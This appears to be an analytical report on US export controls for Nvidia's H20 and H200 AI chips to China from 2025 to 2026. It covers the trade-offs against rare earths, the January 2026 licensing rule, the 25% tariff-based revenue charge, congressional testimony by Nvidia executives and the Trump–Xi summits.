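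Huang argued that the restrictions were helping Huawei, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Officials adopted his argument when they defended the reversal. Sacks said in an interview that H20 sales would deprive Huawei of business (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). Lutnick told CNBC that the US wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

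This argument alone cannot explain the timing, because Huang had been making it while the administration kept the block in place. It is also a reason to sell the chips whatever China does, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the US traded them for magnets. Lutnick made both arguments in one interview, and they are compatible only if he thought the US was seeking a concession from China for chips it was happy to sell anyway.

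The White House said it had relaxed the restrictions partly because China had eased its limits on magnets, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This is probably close to the truth. The truce made the approval easier, and Huang persuaded Trump to grant it. China's concession on magnets then helped officials defend a decision they might not have made for that concession alone.

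### What China delivered

China did allow more rare earth exports. On 7 June, before the London talks, it announced that it had approved "a certain number" of applications. In late July, Greer told reporters in Stockholm that China had blocked its rare earths and "now we're getting them", as Simmons reported in The Spectator. Sanderson's trade figures are broadly consistent with Greer's account. China's magnet exports recovered from their spring slump and ended 2025 above the 2024 total. Those totals cover every destination, so they do not show how much went to American companies. They also do not show how much of the recovery was due to the H20, since China had agreed to resume licensing before the US approved the chip's sale.

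The supply remained insecure. According to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the wider controls of 9 October applied to components for semiconductors and AI, the industry in which the US was restricting China.

Bessent later told senators, in written answers published by the Senate Finance Committee, that the November agreement committed China to "eliminate" its export controls on rare earths. But the April controls stayed in force, and Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, records that China was still granting rare earth licences to individual companies in December. The US therefore obtained a series of licences, and China could slow down their approval again.

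The American side of the exchange was just as uncertain. In August the administration made the H20 licences conditional on Nvidia giving the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese government was urging companies not to buy the chip.

### Whether the US made the control in order to trade it

US officials could have restricted H20 sales a month before the Geneva talks to have something to give away. If so, the US would have given up nothing by lifting the restriction two months after the talks, and China would have made concessions to regain access it had in March. Lutnick's summary gives some reason to suspect this. In the CNBC transcript quoted by Wccftech, he said that the Biden administration had let China buy the chips, "then we held it up", and then the US offered to resume sales in the magnets deal.

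The history of the H20 rule mostly suggests that it was a security measure rather than a bargaining chip. Biden officials had considered restricting the chip, senators from both parties had asked for it in February, and BIS had prepared the rule before China restricted rare earth exports. The supercomputer concern was specific and matched the features the rule covered. If the administration had wanted to bargain with the H20, London was the time to offer it, because American factories were short of magnets, but Hassett ruled it out on the first day. He could have been bluffing, and Bessent's later account implies that the H20 did come up. The pause after the Mar-a-Lago dinner also counts against a purely security-based explanation, since officials convinced of the danger would probably not have shelved the rule for a promise of investment.

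The late May restrictions fit the suspicion much better. The US imposed them after China was slow to carry out its Geneva commitments, negotiated over them within two weeks, and lifted them once China agreed to resume supplies.

Even if security was the reason for the April rule, officials did not explain in July why that reason no longer applied. The H20 had not changed, but Bessent, who called it "very upper-end" in June, placed it "four, five, six levels down the chip stack" by August. Lutnick's better argument was that Huawei's best chip was now comparable. He could have made a stronger claim about computing speed, because IFP's figures imply that the H20 has only about a fifth of the computing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C. But the April rule was about bandwidth, so comparing speed does not address the worry about supercomputers.

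The US most likely restricted the H20 for security reasons and only later treated the restriction as negotiable. If so, the reversal was a real concession, because the US gave up a protection it had thought worth billions of dollars in lost sales. China had less reason to see it as a concession, since its companies had been able to buy the same chip without a licence until April.

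## The decision to allow H200 sales to China

The calm that followed the London talks ended on 29 September 2025, when the US announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the BIS blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later China announced much wider rare earth controls. President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a trade truce that suspended both measures. The published terms did not include AI chips, but on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

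### The terms of the truce

Each government published its own list of terms. The table combines the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) with the list from China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM.

| Subject | What the US agreed to | What China agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Remove 10 percentage points of the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, and keep the 24-point tariff suspended for another year | Suspend or adjust its retaliatory tariffs |
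| Export controls | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspend the controls of 9 October for a year |
| Shipping | Suspend its measures against Chinese shipbuilding and shipping for a year | Suspend its countermeasures for a year |
| In the White House list only | | Issue general licences for rare earths and four other minerals, buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, and end its investigations of US chip companies |

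The US and China traded suspensions of export controls. MOFCOM listed the two suspensions in a single item, and the law firm Wiley, in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, describes the American one as given "in return for" the Chinese one. The US had therefore bargained away a security control for a year. But that control was a blacklist rule, and neither government listed any change to the limits on Nvidia's chips.

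### Blackwell at the summit

Trump had considered making China a much bigger offer. AllSides' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China* (2025) cites current and former officials who told The Wall Street Journal that before the meeting he wanted to discuss a request from Nvidia's Jensen Huang to sell Blackwell chips to China. Keegan's *Trump’s deal offering top Nvidia chips to China was nixed*, which summarises the same report, says Trump was ready to offer the chips in return for relief from China's rare earth restrictions, but advisers including Marco Rubio, Howard Lutnick and Jamieson Greer talked him out of it at the last minute.

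On the flight home, a reporter asked Trump whether he had agreed to sell China more chips. "We did discuss chips," he replied, according to the Senate Democrats' transcript *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025). He said that China would talk to Nvidia about buying them, that the matter was between China and the company, and that the US was "sort of the, uh, arbitrator or the referee". Asked about a weakened Blackwell, he said, "Not the Blackwell." Greer added that Blackwell chips "weren't discussed" and that the talks had focused on rare earths.

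Trump and Greer agreed about Blackwell, but Trump's answer left open whether an older chip had come up, and neither man named the H200. On 4 November the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the US was not interested in selling the most advanced Blackwell to China "at this time", according to The Wire China.

### The announcement of 8 December

Bloomberg reported on 21 November that officials had begun discussing H200 sales. Three days later Lutnick said the decision "sits right on the desk of Donald Trump". He added that Trump was hearing from many advisers and understood Xi "the best". Both reports appear in TTNews' *Trump Reviews Nvidia’s Bid to Sell Chips to China*. Trump met Huang in early December.

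Trump announced the decision on his social network, Truth Social, on the afternoon of 8 December. *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025) reproduces the message. Trump wrote that he had "informed President Xi" that the US would allow Nvidia to ship H200s to approved customers in China and other countries, under conditions that protected national security. He added that Xi had "responded positively" and that 25% would go to the US government.

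News organisations differed on whether Trump reached an agreement with Xi or made the decision and then told him. Kapoor's *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (2025), published by the German broadcaster DW, says the announcement came "after reaching an agreement" with Xi. NDTV's *Trump Says US Will Allow Sale Of Nvidia H200 AI Chips* also reports Trump saying he had reached an agreement. The two sentences are so alike that they probably come from the same news agency story, and both articles later quote Trump as having "informed" Xi. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, says Trump decided after weeks of deliberation with his advisers and then told Xi.

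Bloomberg's version fits the original message better, since informing someone of a decision is different from agreeing on it with them. Later in the message, Trump wrote that Blackwell and Rubin chips were not "part of this deal", but by "deal" he could have meant the arrangement with Nvidia, because he then offered the same approach to AMD, Intel and other American companies.

China did not confirm either version. The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would allow the purchases, and whether and when the two leaders had communicated about them. The spokesman answered neither question, but said that China had noticed the reports and favoured mutual benefit through cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025*, 2025). Trump is therefore the only source for Xi's reaction. The two men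 had not publicly spoken since November, and nobody has said when or how Trump told him.

The United States most likely made the decision itself, and Trump told Xi before announcing it publicly. He did not need to tell Xi about a change in licensing policy, so his choice to do so and to publicize Xi's reply suggests that he saw the approval partly as a gesture to China.

### What China gave in return

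There is no documented Chinese concession for the H200. Trump's message listed benefits to American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, but nothing that China would do. The omission suggests there was none, because in July Lutnick and Scott Bessent had been quick to claim that the H20 was part of a bargain over magnets. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the US was "getting little in return", and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations called the approval a "unilateral concession" in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*.

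The approval's timing, 39 days after the Busan summit, is weak evidence that it was a delayed concession in return for China's promises there. Both governments had already published what the US gave in return for those promises, and neither list included chips. American and Chinese officials were also in almost constant contact. ICAS (2025), a think tank that follows US–China relations, records a video call on 5 December, three days before the announcement, about carrying out the truce. The leaders planned to meet four times in 2026. Almost any chip approval that winter would therefore have come shortly after one diplomatic event and shortly before another.

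Other events in the same weeks could explain the decision equally well. Huang was lobbying, Congress had just abandoned a proposal to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese government had turned down the H20. Albergotti (2025), who first reported the decision in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, says that some White House officials saw this refusal as a win for Nvidia's Chinese rivals and "went back to the drawing board". They hoped the H200 was powerful enough for China to let it in. On this account, China got a better offer by rejecting a worse one, without conceding anything in return.

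A looser connection with the truce is plausible. A Bloomberg analysis in TTNews' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* noted that the two sides were still negotiating the details of China's rare earth licences, and that China had not yet bought the farm goods it had promised. Trump therefore had a reason to keep Xi content, although Bessent had said on 3 December that China was on track to meet its commitments. But an approval meant to keep relations smooth would not be an exchange, because China would owe nothing new in return.

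The H200 would also have been an odd concession to offer China, because the Chinese government may not have wanted it. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told Bloomberg that what Xi "really wants" is looser controls on chipmaking machines. Chinese companies felt differently, and the head of the AI developer DeepSeek had publicly called the chip shortage his main constraint. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank critical of the sales, told DW that "Chinese firms want H200s" but that the state feared depending on them.

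### Why the H200 and not Blackwell

Officials said publicly that the US could sell an older chip and keep its lead with newer ones. Trump wrote that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would then move to Rubin. Leavitt said that Blackwell would "stay right here in America" and that H200s would go to China only after a security inspection (Yang, 2025, *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

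The administration's reasoning was mostly about Huawei. A person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg that Trump saw little added risk in the H200 because Huawei already sold AI systems of comparable performance. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it every kind to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei, and allowing H200 sales fell between these two extremes.

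White House officials had reportedly compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's NVL72, a system built from 72 Blackwell chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, criticised the comparison in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He accepted that the Huawei system was faster, but replied that it needed more than five times as many chips and argued that China had difficulty making enough of them. He cited an analysis by the firm TechInsights, which found that the key parts of Huawei's Ascend 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei had obtained the Taiwanese parts through a shell company, in breach of US controls, and that route was now closed.

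Moolenaar was probably right about quantity. The White House reportedly expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, but *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, cites outside forecasts of 300,000 and 600,000 for that year. The study opposes the sales, and it says production could be much higher if China solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Even so, both forecasts are far below the White House's figure.

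The Huawei argument also doesn't explain why the administration allowed sales of H200s but not Blackwells. If Huawei really matched a Blackwell system, selling Blackwells would be no riskier than selling H200s. If it matched Blackwell only by using far more chips, which China could not make in large numbers, a million H200s would relieve that shortage. The choice makes more sense as a compromise between the officials who had blocked Blackwell in October and those, such as David Sacks, who wanted American chips to compete with Huawei in its home market. By 12 December Sacks already doubted that this would work. Citing news reports, he said, "They're rejecting our chips," according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

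### Objections to the decision

Most early criticism was about computing power. Several Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure" that would help China build deadlier weapons and mount better cyberattacks, DW reported. Alex Stapp of IFP called it a "massive own goal" because the H200 was much more powerful than the H20. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s, a number he thought possible for 2026, would at least triple the computing power China could add that year.

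Others objected to the way Trump had decided. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, condemned a "haphazard and transactional approach to export policy" in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Eric Hirschhorn, a former Commerce Department official, said in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2025) that it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade". If Hirschhorn meant concessions from China, his complaint conflicts with Horowitz's that the US gave up security for nothing in return, and the public record supports Horowitz.

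Horowitz also warned that China might refuse the H200 and then ask for Blackwell, since it had been offered the H200 after refusing the H20. His colleague Zongyuan Zoe Liu thought the reversal would weaken later controls because China had learned that the US backs down under pressure.

The announcement was awkwardly timed for the US Justice Department. It immediately followed the arrest of two businessmen in a chip-smuggling case (FDD, 2025). In the case, centred on Texas, the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash (The Washington Times, 2025).

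*Trump's H200 approval shows the limits of US tech decoupling* (Wang, 2025), a column in China's state-run China Daily, described the approval as "not a goodwill gesture but a calculated adjustment" after export controls had failed to slow China down.

### The January 2026 rule

The new licensing policy took effect on 15 January 2026, the date by which Moolenaar had asked for a briefing on the evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met. It does not approve any sale, and the presumption of denial still applies without those certifications or a commitment to submit them before export.

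The policy covers chips that are below a limit on processing performance and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below the bandwidth limit and the B300 is above it. Nvidia could not easily get around this by making a weakened Blackwell for China, because the rule ties exports of each chip to its American sales, and a chip made only for China would have none.

US officials review applications case by case only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. They still presume denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Since Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, they have to pass through the US on their way to China.

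| Condition | Who vouches for it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip matches its stated specifications | Exporter | An independent US laboratory, before every shipment |
| US customers have enough supply | Exporter, with data | BIS |
| Sales to China stay under the cap | Exporter, with sales figures | BIS |
| No military use or military users | Exporter | BIS |
| The buyer screens its own customers | Exporter, using the buyer's description | The buyer day to day, BIS on the application |
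| The site is physically secure | Exporter | BIS |

BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certificates by any method it thinks appropriate, but the laboratory is the only outside inspector named in the rule. It must be headquartered in the US, do its testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch and confirms only technical features such as processing performance and bandwidth. Leavitt's "security inspection" therefore checks whether the chips are what Nvidia says they are, not who will use them.

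**US supply.** The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. CNAS doubts that anyone can credibly promise this. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing process and packaging as Blackwell, and its chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output for 2026.

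The rule caps exports of a chip to China at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the US. Its introduction measures the amounts in units and its binding text in total computing power, which are equivalent if every unit of the chip performs the same. The count is a running total from the chip's American launch to the date of the application, rather than a yearly quota. It should grow little because American buyers have mostly moved on to Blackwell.

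CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them in the US, which would cap sales to China at 850,000. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire assumed that all two million had gone to American customers and put the cap at around a million. Either number of H200s would provide more than twice the computing power that CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s.

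The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Blacklisted or military users may not have remote access to them. McGuire notes that the most likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a "Chinese Military Company". CNAS adds that Chinese law requires companies to assist the armed forces and security services, and that the chips could pass to another owner once they were in China.

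**Checks on buyers.** The exporter must obtain a description of how the buyer screens its customers and a list of intended remote users in or from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If a model is trained on the chips, a buyer that rents out computing power must not share the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) with anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees. These rules depend on Chinese cloud companies policing their own customers on behalf of the US government, which CNAS calls unrealistic. CNAS suggests that BIS require technology that reports a chip's location, which Nvidia has reportedly developed. This would help to find chips that had been moved, but would not address remote access.

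*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly describes the guidelines as tough and their enforcement as weak. McGuire went further and argued that the rule would block most or all sales if officials applied it faithfully, and would protect very little if they applied it loosely. He was criticizing the rule as security policy, but the same vagueness would be useful to an administration that wanted to bargain. Officials could refuse almost any application by doubting the exporter's promise about supply, or approve it by accepting the promise. CNAS notes that they could also change the rule or approve sales above the cap.

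## The US government's share of Nvidia's China sales

In August 2025, a month after promising Nvidia licences for the H20, the Trump administration asked for 15% of the company's revenue from selling the chip in China. In December, Trump announced that the government would take 25% for the H200. Both were financial deals with an American company, and China neither took part nor conceded anything in them. China's concession on magnets may have helped win the July decision on the H20, but the 15% was an additional demand that only the chipmakers could meet.

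### The 15% that Nvidia did not pay

The demand covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Cameron (2026) writes in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that both companies agreed to it. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a different account on 2 December 2026, when the leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath. Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that Teter said the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay. He had replied that it would not, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Nvidia then shipped a small number of H20s and paid no share of the proceeds.

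If the payment was ever a condition of the licences, the administration did not enforce it. Teter has an interest in saying that his company never bought a licence, but he was under oath and a false answer would show up in Nvidia's accounts. He spoke only for Nvidia, so AMD may have paid.

The government lost little by not collecting its share, because sales were so low. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in its latest quarter. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. The government's 15% share of that revenue would have been $750 million.

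### How Trump and Huang arrived at 25%

Jensen Huang testified to House members about the H200 negotiation on 1 December 2026. He had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November (Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026)).

According to the transcript Cameron quotes, Huang said that Trump "started at 50 percent". Huang thought this was too high and suggested 15%. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said. The final rate was much closer to Huang's proposal than to Trump's, though Huang's wording suggests that Trump set it and Nvidia accepted it.

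Teter's account the next day sounded less like haggling. He said Trump had been "casting around", asking what would happen with a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and that Huang's role was to explain the commercial effects. He did not mention 50%. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Huang told Trump a 25% fee would make the sales unviable. The two men may have been describing different conversations, but they agree that Trump handled the matter himself and that Huang argued for a lower rate.

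Huang gave a specific answer about the percentages but was not a forthcoming witness in general. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". White House lawyers had sent his team guidance urging him to be thoughtful about what he disclosed, though his own lawyer said they had not told him to withhold anything.

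Huang's warning that a 25% charge would be unviable looks like a bargaining position. Nvidia went on to sell H200s with the charge in place, and its profit margins are high enough to absorb it. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If the H200 earns the average margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make, so a $25 charge would leave Nvidia with about $50. Huang may instead have meant that Nvidia would have to raise its prices and that Chinese customers would refuse to pay them.

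Nvidia also helped negotiate the security conditions in its own licences. Teter said he did this at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. He sent draft terms to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent and asked whether they could comply. They raised concerns and proposed changes, which he passed on to US officials. The Chinese buyers therefore had some say in the terms through Nvidia, whereas in the Geneva and London talks the Chinese government negotiated for itself.

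### Collecting the money through a tariff

The administration had lacked the legal power to collect a share of H20 sales, but it gained that power for the H200 by using a tariff. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law that lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The tariff took effect on 15 January, the same day as the new licensing policy for the H200.

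The US government can charge for Nvidia's sales to China through a tariff, a tax on imports, because its licensing policy makes the chips pass through the United States.

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. The chips go to the United States for the required laboratory test.
3. US customs charges 25% of the chips' value when they enter the country.
4. The chips go on to the approved buyer in China under the export licence.

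Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they later re-export, through a refund called drawback. Drawback would have defeated the tariff's purpose here, and the proclamation forbids it, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). The proclamation also limits the use of foreign trade zones, where companies can hold or process imports before paying duty. Chips that enter a zone keep the tariff rate that applied on arrival, so an importer cannot lower the duty by building them into a different product there.

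The tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X takes 25% of the value of chips bound for China but exempts most chips that stay in the United States. Supply Chain Dive lists exemptions for American data centres, research and development, and consumer products outside data centres.

The tariff is fairly clearly linked to Trump's December 2025 announcement, since it has the same rate and names the chip he had agreed to release. *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (Clifford, 2026) cites a Bloomberg headline that called the tariff "Part of Nvidia Deal". Nvidia confirmed that it received a licence in February for a small number of H200s and that the chips faced the 25% tariff, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*.

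The tariff still differs slightly from a share of revenue. The government collects it when the chips enter the United States, so it gets the money even if China later refuses to let them in. Nvidia can also raise its prices so that its Chinese customers pay part of the tariff.

### What the charge was worth in one quarter

Kress told investors in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25% charge on those sales would be $600 million. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so the Chinese sales were about 2% of revenue and the charge would be about 0.5%.

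The table applies the other rates to the same sales. Its last row uses the cost of making the chips instead of their price.

| Basis of the charge | Calculation | US government receives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the sale price | 0.25 × $2.4 billion | $600 million |
| 15% of the sale price, as Huang proposed | 0.15 × $2.4 billion | $360 million |
| 50% of the sale price, Trump's first figure according to Huang | 0.50 × $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
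| 25% of the manufacturing cost | 0.25 × about $0.6 billion | About $150 million |

The $600 million is an estimate, not a reported payment. It assumes all the products were H200s, not H20s, and that they entered the United States in the quarter Nvidia sold them. It also assumes customs valued them at the price the Chinese customers paid.

That assumption about value makes the biggest difference. Customs charges the tariff on a product's declared value at import, which may differ from its final price. If Nvidia imports chips it has bought from its manufacturers and then resells them, the declared value could be closer to what it paid. The government would then collect around $150 million, or about 6% of the sales. Its true share could be anywhere between about 6% and 25%.

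### The legal objections

Teter gave two legal reasons for refusing to pay the 15%. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law under which BIS issues licences, bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

Together the two rules make the 15% hard to defend. Officials could try to avoid the constitutional ban by calling it a fee rather than a tax, since the government may charge exporters for services they use. But in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo and did not match the exporters' use of the ports. A share of revenue has the same weakness, because BIS does not do ten times as much work on a licence worth ten times as much. And if the 15% were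 a fee for handling the licence, it would conflict with the 2018 Act.

The government's better argument would be that the payment was voluntary, because a company may give the Treasury money and a contract is not a tax. But this is hard to believe if the company can get its licence only by paying, and harder still if its lawyer told officials that it would not pay. Teter's testimony shows that Nvidia thought the government needed legal authority it did not have but, as Gooding points out, it does not show that the administration collected anything unlawfully.

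The tariff avoids much of this trouble because Congress authorized the President to impose tariffs under Section 232, customs can already collect the money, and the charge formally falls on an import. The administration may have chosen this route because of objections like Teter's, but the only evidence for that is the order of events.

A critic could still argue that the tariff is an export tax in practice. It singles out chips that are leaving the country, the owner cannot claim a refund when the chips are exported, and the licensing policy requires them to enter the United States first. The government could answer that the duty is due on arrival, whatever happens to the chips later, and that Nvidia could avoid it by selling them to American customers.

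The official reason for the tariff is also weak. VATupdate (2026), summarising a White House fact sheet, says that Trump acted because the country relies on imported semiconductors and cannot make enough of its own. A tariff could address this by making foreign chips more expensive for American buyers, but this one exempts the chips that American data centres and laboratories depend on and taxes chips that are then sent abroad. The tariff makes much more sense as a way to collect Trump's 25%.

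Nvidia, which bears the charge most directly, has little reason to challenge it in court. It needs the same government to approve its licences, and Huang told the House members that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us". He estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

### Whether payment makes the sales any safer

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to the 15% arrangement when it became public. "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue," he said. After hearing Huang testify in December 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

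Critics argue that a chip can do the same things in China whether or not Nvidia has paid for permission to send it. If the sale is too dangerous to allow, giving the government 25% of the price does not make it safe. If the sale is safe, the government has no security reason to block it and is charging Nvidia to remove an obstacle that should not exist. Mario Morales of the market research firm IDC drew the second conclusion, saying that national security "is not really the issue" with export controls and asking why other companies should not do the same if Nvidia and AMD had "paid to play" (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump*).

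The administration has replied that the sales are safe because the H20 is weak and the H200 licences carry conditions, so the money is simply an extra benefit for taxpayers. Huang recalled that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

This answer is consistent, but it depends entirely on the other safeguards, and Teter's evidence about them was not reassuring. When asked whether Nvidia had verified all the H200 shipments to China, he said, "I don't think we have." He knew of no reviews in China to confirm that authorised customers were using the chips. He added that Nvidia's new tracking system was not well suited to the Hopper generation.

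A charge could reduce the risk in two ways. It could pay for inspections of data centres in China, although a tariff on arrival does not require any. It could also make the chips so expensive that Chinese companies bought fewer of them. This would provide modest protection, and it is the only case in which a higher rate would improve security. But the administration would lose revenue, and Huang's account suggests that Trump was more interested in revenue than in security.

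The rate does not appear to depend on how powerful the chip is, although a charge meant to reflect danger would be higher for a stronger chip. When House members asked about selling Blackwell to China, Huang said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25%.

The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. At the price-based rate, 25% of Huang's $100 billion market would be worth $25 billion a year, about ten times what the government would collect in a year at the October quarter's pace. Cameron reports that Trump told the New York Post he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, and that Semafor said officials were taking the idea seriously, though Trump had not raised it with the company. As a shareholder, the government would profit from Nvidia's sales while also deciding which ones were too dangerous to allow.

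## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and in Shenzhen on 19 November. By the first meeting, Nvidia could legally sell H200s to China with US licences, so US officials could offer licences at all three. They approved about ten Chinese buyers around the time of the Beijing meeting. But chips do not appear in the White House's list of results from Beijing, or in the Chinese government's accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings.

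### What China promised in Beijing

Trump's trip was the first by a US president to China since 2017. The White House published the official American account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft for its airlines, its first commitment to buy Boeings since 2017. It also promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, prorated for 2026. If the count began at the summit, the 2026 share would be a little under $11 billion and the total about $45 billion. China renewed the expired registrations of more than 400 American beef plants and resumed poultry imports from states free of the most dangerous bird flu.

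The farm purchases are in addition to the soybeans China had agreed to buy in October 2025, so the Beijing summit produced no new soybean commitment. It produced no energy commitment either, since the White House's list includes no oil, gas or coal.

China promised much less on rare earths. It "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about its limits on selling the equipment and technology for producing and processing rare earths. The White House gives no date or quantity for either promise. The equipment promise could matter more in the long run, because China's leverage comes mostly from refining, and American companies could use Chinese equipment to build refineries. By the Americans' account, these promises were vaguer than the 2025 truce, which Scott Bessent had said committed China to "eliminate" its controls.

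It is hard to tell how short supplies were at the time. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* puts Chinese rare earth exports about 50% below their level before the restrictions, but does not specify which products or buyers. Sanderson's figures showed that total magnet exports were higher in 2025 than in 2024.

The two leaders also set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade. According to the White House, the Board of Trade lets the two governments manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". It was therefore not designed to deal with advanced AI chips, which the US restricts because it considers them sensitive.

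The White House's list names no tariff cut, licence or other American concession in return, but an administration advertising its achievements has little reason to mention what it gave up. China may have agreed without a concession, since it had an obvious interest in keeping the trade truce going and its airlines and food importers presumably wanted at least some of the goods. If it did receive a concession that neither government published, the most obvious candidate is the approval of H200 buyers that same week.

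### The approval of about ten buyers

Shortly before the leaders met on 14 May, the US cleared roughly ten Chinese technology companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a CNBC report cited by The Next Web. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo were among them.

If ten companies each bought their full allowance, they would receive 750,000 chips in total. CNAS had estimated that the January rule would allow 850,000, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million. On IFP's figures, 750,000 H200s have as much processing power as about five million H20s. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wrote that giving China the technology "is dangerous and threatens our lead in the AI race".

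None of these chips had reached the approved buyers when the summit ended. The US had already issued licences, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* attributes the delay to Chinese restrictions on purchases.

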